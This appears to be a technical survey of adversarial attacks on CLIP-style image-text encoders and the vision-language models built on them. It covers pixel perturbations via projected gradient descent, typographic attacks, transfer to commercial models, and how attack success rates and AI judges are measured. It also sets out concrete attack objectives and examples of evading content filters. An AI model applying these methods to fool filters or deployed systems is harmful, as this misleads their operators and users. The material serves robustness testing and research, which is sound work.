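# Contrastive vision-language embeddings in adversarial image attacks and defences

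## How paired image-text encoders work and how they are fooled

A contrastive encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that developers train together on pictures and their captions. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its caption. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Engineers use CLIP and its successors to label photographs, search image collections and supply language models with visual input.

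An attacker has two main ways of altering an image to mislead a paired image-text encoder. One is to change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the other is to put misleading words in the picture. Both move the image's embedding to the wrong place.

### Training on matching pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both of CLIP's networks from scratch. They had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people describe similar pictures in very different words. They switched to the easier task of matching N images in a batch to their N captions. Their batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real.

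The measure of how well an image and a text match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two embeddings. It runs from −1 to 1. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm is of the probability assigned to the correct caption for image i, among all captions in the batch. The second is of the probability assigned to the correct image for caption i, among all images in the batch. The loss falls when matching pairs become more similar or mismatched pairs become less similar.

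The formula rewards correct matching on ordinary images from the web. It has no term that keeps an embedding stable when someone changes the pixels slightly, and CLIP's training included no such changes. The only alteration to the training images was a random square crop.

Later models use different losses, but they still consist of two encoders whose embeddings users compare by angle. SigLIP, a widely used successor, judges each image-text pair separately instead of making the pairs in a batch compete, as *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains. This makes very large batches more efficient to process.

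### Classification without training on the classes

Once trained, CLIP can label images from categories that nobody trained it to distinguish. The user writes down the candidate labels, usually inside a template such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. The image encoder embeds the picture. The label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding wins. This is zero-shot classification, and the probability of label k, for an image embedding f and label embeddings t₁, t₂ and so on, is

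p(k) = exp( cos(f, tₖ)/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(f, tⱼ)/τ )

Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. CLIP thus matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures, without using any of those pictures. The wording of the labels matters a good deal. Putting the class name into the "photo of" template added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. A bare class name can also be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" category for the machine and another for the bird.

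The temperature τ controls how confident the classifier's answers look. CLIP learns it during training, starting from 0.07, with the scaling capped so that τ cannot fall below 0.01. In use, τ is typically 0.01, so the classifier multiplies every similarity by 100 before turning it into a probability.

For example, a photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.27 to the label "dog" and 0.22 to the label "cat". Dividing these by 0.01 gives 27 and 22, so the odds in favour of "dog" are e⁵, about 148 to 1, and its probability is 99.3%. If an alteration of the image shifts the similarities to 0.23 and 0.25, the scaled values become 23 and 25. The odds are then e², about 7 to 1, in favour of "cat", and the probability of "dog" falls to about 12%. This alteration widens the angle between the image and "dog" from 74.3 to 76.7 degrees and narrows the angle between the image and "cat" from 77.3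 to 75.5 degrees.

Temperature changes the stated confidence but never the ranking of the labels, so it did not cause the switch from "dog" to "cat". At the starting value of 0.07, the original photograph would have given "dog" only 67%, and the altered one would still have come out as "cat". The answer is fragile because the similarity scores of the right and wrong labels begin only 0.05 apart, on a scale two units long, so a small movement of the embedding is enough to swap them. A 99% probability is therefore poor evidence that an image is far from the boundary of its category.

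### Finding the small change that does the damage

Long before CLIP, researchers knew that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a label they chose. They found one for every image and every network they studied, usually too faint to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. One of their comparisons, on handwritten digits, shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

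Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the weakness to networks behaving almost linearly. In a linear function, each pixel contributes its value times a weight. If every pixel shifts slightly in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the small changes add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so the total change in the output can be large even when the change to each pixel is invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists five later attempts at an explanation, but this one led directly to a fast attack that computes which way to move each pixel and moves them all once.

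Researchers define "small" with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. They usually state it as a fraction of 255, because image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. The budget is a rough stand-in for what people can see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues adopted it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) but called for fuller measures of visual similarity.

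The same work made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way of spending the budget. It repeats the one-step method with smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the current image xᵗ through the model and compute the loss L for the correct label y. A high loss means that the model gives that label a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign tells whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
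4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original or has left the valid range, and return to step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the pulling back:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) ) )

For CLIP, the gradient runs from the loss through the cosine similarities and the image encoder to the pixels, while the label embeddings stay fixed.

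Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture explains why PGD became the default test. However, they worked with small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, so their results don't show that it holds for contrastive encoders.

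An attacker who has CLIP's weights can defeat an undefended version almost completely without using the method at full strength. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) attacked OpenAI's released ViT-B/32 version with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps of 1/255 each, enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range. Average accuracy across 13 image-classification datasets fell from 62.57% to 0.11%. Accuracy on photographs of cat and dog breeds fell from 87.44% to zero, and it was below 1% on every dataset.

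An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and gradients of the victim model, the model that the attack is meant to fool, and black-box if the attacker lacks them. A black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on an openly available model, called a surrogate encoder, and hope that it also works on the victim. If it does, researchers say that the attack transfers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The PGD procedure above is untargeted because it only drives the image away from its correct label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, so the attacker reverses the sign and reduces the loss for that label. With an encoder, the attacker can instead pick a target image and adjust the pixels until the two embeddings are close, which requires no labels. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal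 Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, point out that targeted attacks are particularly hard to transfer because the perturbation has to carry the same meaning in models with different encoders, whereas an untargeted one only has to cause a mistake.

### Words as an attack

The other family of attacks came from research into how CLIP works internally. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single units in CLIP's image encoder and found many that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and a picture of the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes as a finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP and noticed that it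 used text in images to classify them, suggested trying to exploit this in an attack.

The team stuck handwritten labels on ordinary objects and photographed them. The labels often changed the classification. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the case that the press picked up, in which an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" was classified as an iPod. This is a typographic attack, which places readable words, called the attack text, in an image or scene so that a model follows them instead of the picture.

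A few photographs are weak evidence of how often the attack works, so Goh and colleagues automated it. They printed a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted the attack as successful when its intended class became the top answer. With eight copies of "pizza" on one picture of a chihuahua, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. Results for four of the attack texts follow.

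| Attack text | Intended class | Share of pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are for words that the team had selected. It found some by looking for units sensitive to particular strings and others by trying ImageNet's short class names and keeping those that worked, so an arbitrary word would do worse. The rates also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of a mid-sized CLIP encoder. The experiment shows that written words can dominate the result, but it does not measure how often they do so in general.

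A written word in an image can strongly affect CLIP's embedding because CLIP learned to match images with text, and a great many images on the web contain text. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a count in which half the images in LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, contain text. When a caption repeats the words on a sign or a book cover, recognising the letters is a very good way to find the right caption. The paper describes the attack text as pushing the image's embedding towards the word's meaning. In the earlier example, similarity to "cat" rises because the picture now contains the word "cat".

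### Hidden pixels and legible words compared

Both kinds of attack shift the image's embedding towards a wrong label and away from the right one, so everything computed from that embedding goes wrong too. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Stanislav Fort tried both on the same images in *Pixels still beat text*. He pasted handwritten class names onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Stickers with the correct name raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on all 10,000 test images. A pixel perturbation, typically found in fewer than 100 gradient steps, still flipped images with correct stickers to other classes. When Fort put a new sticker on the perturbed image and then perturbed it again, the answer tended to follow the most recent change.

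Fort also tried allowing pixel changes only inside the sticker. With the same budget, these changes often failed to alter the answer, and the word still had its effect. Fort noted that the small area may explain this, and these were individual cases without a success rate. Still, they suggest that the response to written words is more robust than the response to the rest of the picture.

In other respects the two families are nearly opposites. A pixel perturbation may change every pixel, but by no more than ε. It is meant to go unnoticed by people, and computing it requires the gradients of a model, either the victim or a surrogate. A typographic attack is in plain sight. It can change pixels by any amount, though in the examples above it leaves more than nine tenths of them untouched. Anyone with a pen can carry it out on a physical object without knowing anything about the network.

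There is also a dispute about whether a sticker exposes an error at all. Fort held that it should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. This view has some merit, because a zero-shot classifier has to choose from the labels it is given. If the list includes "apple" and "iPod" but not "apple with a note on it", both answers partly fit the picture. The same argument does not apply to an invisible perturbation, which leaves the content of the picture unchanged. For someone running a content filter, a wrong label is a problem in either case. The distinction matters more for designing defences. Sensitivity to faint pixel patterns has no evident use for the system's owner, but the ability to recognise words is useful, and a defence that removed it altogether would make the encoder worse at handling signs, documents and labels.

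### What is built on these encoders

Most developers use CLIP as part of a larger system. An image search system, for example, stores an embedding of every image in a collection and returns the images whose embeddings are closest to that of a typed query. An attacker who can move an image's embedding can make the image appear for unrelated queries or keep it out of the results where it belongs. Other developers freeze the encoder's weights and train a small classifier on its output. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* tests CLIP and SigLIP in this role, using them to tell live faces from spoofs. Wang and colleagues list systems that use CLIP to detect unknown objects on roads, hateful content, fake news and illegal outdoor advertising.

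The most prominent use of these encoders is now in large vision-language models (LVLMs), which are language models that also take images. In a common design, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and produces an embedding for each. A small network called a projector converts these embeddings into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. LLaVA, an influential open model, uses this design to join a frozen CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how LLaVA's developers first trained only the projector, on images and captions, with everything else fixed.

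Developers still build vision-language models around existing vision encoders. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) attaches a frozen vision encoder to the large text-only model GLM-5.2 and trains only the projector. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds 210 large vision-language models from 70 off-the-shelf encoders and three language models, training the projector first and the language model later. Contrastive encoders are the most popular choice, according to *Scope* (2025), but *Penguin-VL* (2026) initialises its vision encoder from a small text-only language model instead.

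A weakness in the encoder can pass to the larger system that uses it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker alters image A until the encoder's output for it is identical to its output for image B. The rest of the system then receives the same numbers for both images and must treat A as B. Even a more capable language model could not correct the error, because the information that distinguishes the images never reaches it. If the encoder is public, the attacker can download it and run PGD on it with full white-box access, even when the rest of the system is secret.

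Real cases fall short of this in three ways. An attack brings the outputs close together but rarely makes them equal. Zero-shot classification uses one embedding for the whole image, while LVLMs of the LLaVA type use patch embeddings, so a perturbation that shifts the whole-image embedding may leave much correct information in the patch embeddings. Developers may also train the encoder further after downloading it, in which case the product's encoder differs from the published one. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) reports that PaliGemma started from a SigLIP encoder and was then trained further on other tasks, and *Penguin-VL* reports that Qwen3-VL continued from public SigLIP 2-type checkpoints. Jia and colleagues accordingly write only that LVLMs "may also inherit" the vulnerabilities of their encoders.

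However, adversarial images made using a related model can be enough to fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digit images made for one small network on others with different designs, and the images caused error rates from 2% to 87%. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. Because the results vary so widely, a successful attack on a public encoder is a reason to test the system built on it, but cannot replace that test.

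## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that meet a study's stated criterion of success. For a classifier, this criterion is easy to define because a label is either right or wrong. A large vision-language model answers in sentences, so whether a caption about ducks beside a dock counts as a description of geese on a lake depends on how strictly someone scores it. The rate also depends on the attacker's knowledge, the budget and the images. A tester who chooses the criterion or any of these conditions after seeing the results can easily favour one outcome without meaning to.

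### The attacker, the budget and the images

"Black-box" covers attackers of very different strength. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, observe that most earlier work on attacking LVLMs through the vision encoder assumed that the surrogate and victim had the same encoder or very similar ones. Such an attacker lacks the victim's language model but has the part that processes the image. They test a weaker attacker, who has only public encoders and cannot query the victim while making the image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, distinguish this kind of transfer attack from one in which the attacker queries the victim and adjusts the image based on its answers. A test plan should specify which kind of attacker it covers.

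The budget looks like a single number, but its definition varies. Zhang and colleagues give theirs as 8/255, but their attack allows larger changes than that in the parts of the picture that matter most to its caption. If m is the relevance of a pixel, m̄ the average relevance over the image and r a constant, which they set to 0.2, a pixel's allowance is

ε(pixel) = rε + (1 − r)ε · m/m̄

Under this formula, a pixel of average relevance may change by up to 8/255, an irrelevant pixel by up to 1.6/255, and a pixel with three times the average relevance by up to 20.8/255. Because 8/255 is the average of these limits across the image, it is not comparable with an 8/255 limit that applies to every pixel.

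The tester must also choose between targeted and untargeted success, which can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues report 81.7% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their untargeted attack. M-Attack, a targeted attack that computes its perturbations on public CLIP encoders, reaches between 23% and 29% on the same model with twice the nominal budget. These rates are not directly comparable, because the untargeted attack only has to spoil the caption. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, also examined what models wrote when three earlier targeted attacks failed. Depending on the attack and the model, between 6% and 76% of these answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Many of them would count as successes in an untargeted test.

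An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts images that the model gets wrong without any attack. In their classification and question-answering tests, Zhang and colleagues count a success only when an answer that was correct on the clean image becomes incorrect. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about pictures, and 50.3% of the answers matched the reference exactly on clean images, compared with 12.1% on attacked images. The success rate could be reported as 87.9%, the share of attacked answers that were wrong, although 49.7% were wrong before the attack. It could also be reported as the share of all answers that the attack turned from right to wrong, which is at least 38.2%, or as the share of originally right answers that it turned wrong, which is at least 76%.

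For untargeted tests, the most informative measure is usually the attack's success rate on images the victim model classified correctly before the attack, provided that the report also gives clean accuracy. This measure uses a different set of test images for each victim model, so a tester who wants to compare models should also give the result on the images that all of them classified correctly.

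### Scoring an answer in free text

Most recent studies score targeted attacks by comparing captions. The victim model describes the attacked image and, separately, the target image. Another language model, the judge, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. This rating goes by the name GPTScore. Li and colleagues published a prompt for the judge that later papers have reused. It asks for a high score if both texts have the same main subject, and it tells the judge to ignore small differences in detail and not to penalise extra information unless it contradicts the other text. It also defines the scale:

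| Score | Meaning given to the judge |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly identical in meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, highly related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some details differ |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, different perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings |

An attack succeeds if its score exceeds a cut-off τ. For N attacked images with scores s₁ to s_N,

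ASR(τ) = (100/N) × (number of images with sᵢ > τ)

Li and colleagues set τ at 0.3. Nie and colleagues set it at 0.5, as do Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. A score of 0.4, which on the scale above means that the captions share a theme but do not describe the same thing, counts as a success at the 0.3 threshold but a failure at 0.5. The two later papers also report the average score, which does not depend on a cut-off.

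In one example from Nie and colleagues, the source image shows a motorboat and the target shows a field of sheep. Several models described sheep inside a truck or trailer, and one called the picture surreal and digitally manipulated. A judge that is lenient towards extra information may well give credit for the sheep, though anyone reading the caption would suspect that something was wrong with the image. Testers who are worried about attacks going unnoticed should score separately whether the original content has vanished from the answer.

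Li and colleagues offer a second measure, the Keyword Matching Rate (KMR). People first label each target image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then checks which of them appear in the victim's description, accepting words of similar meaning. KMR is the share of images for which the fraction of matched keywords reaches a cut-off of 0.25 (at least one keyword), 0.5 (more than half) or 1.0 (all of them). Because labelling is slow, Li and colleagues did it for 100 images and switched to GPTScore at several cut-offs for 1,000.

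On those 100 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 95% by GPTScore, but 82%, 54% and 13% at the three keyword cut-offs. Only 13 descriptions matched all of the target's keywords, and at least 13 images counted as successes by GPTScore even though their descriptions matched none of them.

Keywords can also match by chance. AttackVLM, an older method that uses a single encoder, had a success rate of 8% on GPT-4o at the loosest keyword cut-off, whether the perturbation budget was 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. Because the rate stayed the same when the budget quadrupled, it seems to reflect chance overlap between source and target pictures, which might both contain a person or a street. Scoring the clean source images against the same keywords would show whether this is the case.

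Untargeted attacks on captions have no target description to compare the new caption with. Zhang and colleagues again use a model as judge, and also measure the CLIP similarity between the victim model's new caption and the clean image. For LLaVA, their attack lowered this similarity from 0.315 to 0.297, while the judge counted 55.4% of attacks as successful. Such a small drop is hard to interpret by itself, so similarity works better as a supplement to a success rate than as a replacement.

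### What moving the cut-off does

Wang and colleagues published results for their own method, PRAF-Attack, at five cut-offs for success, using the same images and captions each time.

| Cut-off | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 2.1% |
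| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the attack nearly always works on GPT-4o and works more than half the time on GPT-5.4. At 0.8, it works about half the time on GPT-4o and about one time in six on GPT-5.4. The cut-off also affects comparisons between attacks. PRAF-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 is 2.6 times M-Attack's at the lowest cut-off in the table and 8.4 times at 0.8.

PRAF-Attack ranks first at every threshold, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its advantage does not depend on the choice of threshold. That is fair for PRAF-Attack, but the ranking below it is less stable. On GPT-4o, MPCAttack beats M-Attack-v2 by 87.9% to 83.9% at a threshold of 0.5 but loses to it by 38.3% to 39.5% at 0.8. The threshold even changes which method ranks first in Li and colleagues' results on Claude 3.5, where the rival method AnyAttack beat M-Attack by 21.1% to 19.4% at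 0.3 but lost to it by 4.6% to 5.5% at 0.4.

The tester should choose the cut-off according to the harm in question, since no cut-off is correct for every purpose. If the concern is that a filter will miss a weapon because the model describes a kitchen, a rough match to the kitchen should count as a success. If an attacker needs the model to report a particular product or event, only a close match should count. The tester should also publish the whole curve of success rate against cut-off, which requires no new measurements once the scores exist.

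### Why the same attack gets different figures

The title of the M-Attack paper promises a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues later ran the attack on the same model and got 68.1%. This looks like a failed replication until one lines up the settings. The headline figure of 95% comes from 100 images at a cut-off of 0.3. Li and colleagues also ran 1,000 images, and these results can stand next to the later ones:

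| Cut-off | M-Attack on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues | M-Attack on GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 68.1% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.4% |

At equal cut-offs, the attack does slightly better in the replication, if anything, and at cut-offs of 0.7 and above the two sets of results agree to within two percentage points. Most of the apparent decline comes from the difference in cut-off. Some comes from using 1,000 images instead of 100, which lowered the success rate at a cut-off of 0.3 from 95% to 86.8%.

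In the first column, the rates at 0.6 and 0.7 are identical, so the judge gave no scores between those values. In the second column, almost a tenth of the images fall in that range. Different judge models would explain the discrepancy, and so might different handling of scores exactly on a cut-off.

A harder case is M-Attack on GPT-5.4, for which Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 23.0% and Nie and colleagues 29.1%. Both used a cut-off of 0.5, a budget of 16/255, 300 optimisation steps, the same three CLIP surrogates and 1,000 source images from the same 2017 competition. If each set of 1,000 pairs is treated as a random sample, the 6.1-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain all of it.

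Several settings differ or may differ between the two studies. Each team drew its own random target photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Wang and colleagues queried the companies' official interfaces, while Nie and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Wang and colleagues fixed the request at one sentence of no more than 20 words. Nie and colleagues do not state their captioning request, and neither team names its judge model.

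The gap varies by model. M-Attack's rate in the second paper is 6.1 points higher on GPT-5.4, 10.3 points higher on Gemini 3.1 and 1.4 points lower on Claude 4.6. A uniformly more generous judge would not produce this pattern. Part of the Gemini gap may come from a difference in model version, since Nie and colleagues tested a "flash-lite" preview and the other paper lists only "Gemini-3.1". The published details are not enough to separate any other causes. It is therefore safer to rerun a baseline attack in one's own set-up before comparing a new result with it, as both teams did.

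### How far to trust the judge

There is little direct evidence on how often a judge's verdict about two captions matches a person's. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of their keyword matches by hand but did not report a rate of agreement. The most thorough audit of judges in attack research, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), covers only text. It examines jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model comply with harmful requests. The audit includes five attack methods against four open models, with 6,642 human labels of whether the answer was harmful.

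An automatic judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to contested answers, because people labelled only answers that one judge had flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Comparing two one-sentence captions is also a different task from recognising harmful compliance, and probably an easier one. The audit is a good reason to check a caption judge, but it does not provide an error rate for one.

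Its correction does carry over. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged successes that people confirm. Suppose a judge reports 60% success and people confirm nine in ten of a random sample of those successes. The corrected rate is 54%. This removes false successes but does not restore real ones that the judge missed, so people should label some of the rejected cases too:

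corrected ASR = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of rejected cases that people call successes

If people overturn 5% of the rejections in the example, the estimate rises to 56%. The labellers should not know which verdict the judge gave.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in the audit, an attack that tries many variants of a prompt and keeps the most promising answer had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction. With enough attempts, the judge will wrongly count some harmless answer as a success. The same could happen in an image test that counts the best of many captions.

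### Attacks and defences tested at different budgets

Studies of transfer attacks usually set ε at 16/255, as all three papers that report M-Attack do in their main tests. Many papers on defences test at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Li and colleagues ran M-Attack at three budgets, on 100 images with a cut-off of 0.3, and the results show how much hangs on this:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
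|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

An attack known for succeeding nine times in ten on GPT-4o succeeds about one time in four at the largest perturbation budget the defence papers use. But Su and Balogh's white-box attack defeated an undefended CLIP within that budget.

The two literatures thus differ in budget, in the attacker's knowledge and often in the criterion of success. A defence that works at 4/255 may fail at 16/255, and a 60% success rate against an undefended commercial model at 16/255 is no evidence that the attack would beat a defended encoder at 4/255. Comparing their results requires running the same attack on the same defence across the whole range of budgets, for example at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255.

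Larger budgets also make it less plausible that people will not notice the change. Wang and colleagues measured structural similarity, where 1 means that two images are identical, and found averages between 0.64 and 0.74 for the seven attacks limited to 16/255. Attacks with the same limit may also differ widely in how much they change pixels on average. Li and colleagues reported an average change of about 8/255 for M-Attack and about 15/255 for an older method, SSA-CWA, so the average is worth reporting alongside the maximum.

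### The minimum a report should state

Anyone repeating a test needs at least the following:

- the surrogate encoders, whether the victim uses any of them, how many queries the attacker may make and, for a defended system, whether the attacker knows the defence;
- the budget and its exact definition, the number of steps, the image size and the file format (JPEG compression alone cut M-Attack's average success on four open models from 60.7% to 40.8% in tests by Wang and colleagues);
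- the list of source and target images, how the tester chose them, and the rule for images that the model already gets wrong;
- the victim's full identifier, the access route, the date, the request and the sampling settings;
- the judge model, its prompt, the cut-off, whether a score equal to the cut-off counts, and the result of a human check.

Nie and colleagues add that testers should keep random seeds and raw responses, because a provider can update a model behind an unchanged name.

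Two controls should be scored in the same way as the attack, against the same target. The first is the clean source image. If 5% of clean images pass, an attack that reaches 8% has added little. The second is the source image with random noise at the same budget, made for instance by moving every pixel value up or down by ε at random. In an untargeted test, if the victim model fails on noise as often as on the attack, it is weak on degraded images in general, and the failures can't be credited to optimising the perturbation.

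Commercial models can give different answers to the same image, so each image needs several queries. An evaluation should report the average success rate per query and, separately, the share of images that succeed at least once. The second figure can be much larger. If each query had a 23% chance of success and the queries were independent, the chance of at least one success in three queries would be 54%. Clean images and noise need the same number of queries.

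Every success rate needs an uncertainty interval. For a rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either side with 100 images and about 3 with 1,000. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 69% for PRAF-Attack against GPT-5.4 in a 100-pair test and 60.8% in the full 1,000-pair test. The interval for the smaller test runs from about 59% to 77%, so the two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the smaller test would overestimate the attack. When two attacks are tested on the same images, the interval should be for the difference between their success rates, calculated image by image, because some images are hard for both.

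## Making adversarial images when the encoder is known

A tester who has an encoder's weights can compute how any change to the pixels moves the image's embedding. The main decision is then where to move the embedding. Published attacks differ considerably in implementation, but nearly all optimise one of three objectives or a mixture of them, usually with PGD.

### Three objectives

Write f(x) for the embedding of image x, g(t) for the embedding of text t, and δ for a perturbation within the budget ε. The attacker can do any of the following:

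- push the image away from its own embedding, by minimising cos( f(x+δ), f(x) ), or away from its caption c, by minimising cos( f(x+δ), g(c) );
- pull it towards a chosen text t\*, by maximising cos( f(x+δ), g(t\*) );
- pull it towards a target image x\*, by maximising cos( f(x+δ), f(x\*) ).

An attacker can push an image away from its own embedding using only the image encoder and the image, without captions, labels or knowledge of what the larger system does. This makes the attack a good first test of whether the system breaks at all. However, an unaltered image has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero and PGD started from the original image never moves. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, avoid this by adding a little random noise before the first step. Pushing the image away from a caption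 doesn't have this problem, but it requires the text encoder and a caption.

Pulling an image's embedding towards that of a text also requires both the image and text encoders. This method suits systems that themselves compare images with text, such as zero-shot classifiers and image search. Someone testing a content filter could use the filter's wording for a harmless category as the target text t\*.

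Pulling an adversarial image's embedding towards that of a target image requires the image encoder and one target picture. This is the natural choice for attacking an LVLM that works from patch embeddings, because the target picture supplies an embedding for every patch. CLIP was trained to match captions only to whole images, so it provides no text embedding to use as a target for a single patch.

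### The gap between images and text

A contrastive encoder places images and text in the same space, but in separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found this with CLIP when they embedded 5,000 captioned photographs. All the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the image and caption groups were 0.82 apart.

On average, two random embeddings of the same kind are more similar than a random image and a random caption by half the square of that distance, or about 0.34. A correct caption raises the similarity by less than this. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) measured an average similarity of 0.29 between pictures and their correct labels, and 0.09 between pictures and random labels, in ImageBind, an encoder that extends CLIP to sound and other inputs. Two unrelated photographs are therefore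 usually closer to each other than either is to its own caption.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the two networks' random starting weights, which put their outputs in different narrow cones, and to contrastive training, which keeps those outputs apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation in which a gap appeared by the end of training even without those initial differences, and attributes the gap to the contrastive objective alone. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

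An important consequence for testers is that an attacked image can leave its original class and still match its original caption. Suppose the similarity between an image and its caption is 0.25. The image's embedding then has a component of length 0.25 in the caption's direction and one of length 0.97 perpendicular to it. If an attack rotates only the perpendicular component by 90 degrees, the image's similarity to its original embedding falls from 1 to 0.06, but its similarity to the caption stays at 0.25. A classifier trained on image embeddings would probably fail on this image, while a caption search could still return the right answer.

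Real attacks seldom disrupt classification without also disrupting retrieval. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) altered images to move their embeddings away from the originals on one encoder. The share of images for which nine other encoders ranked a correct caption first fell by 42%. But success on a classifier does not guarantee success on retrieval, so a tester should measure both.

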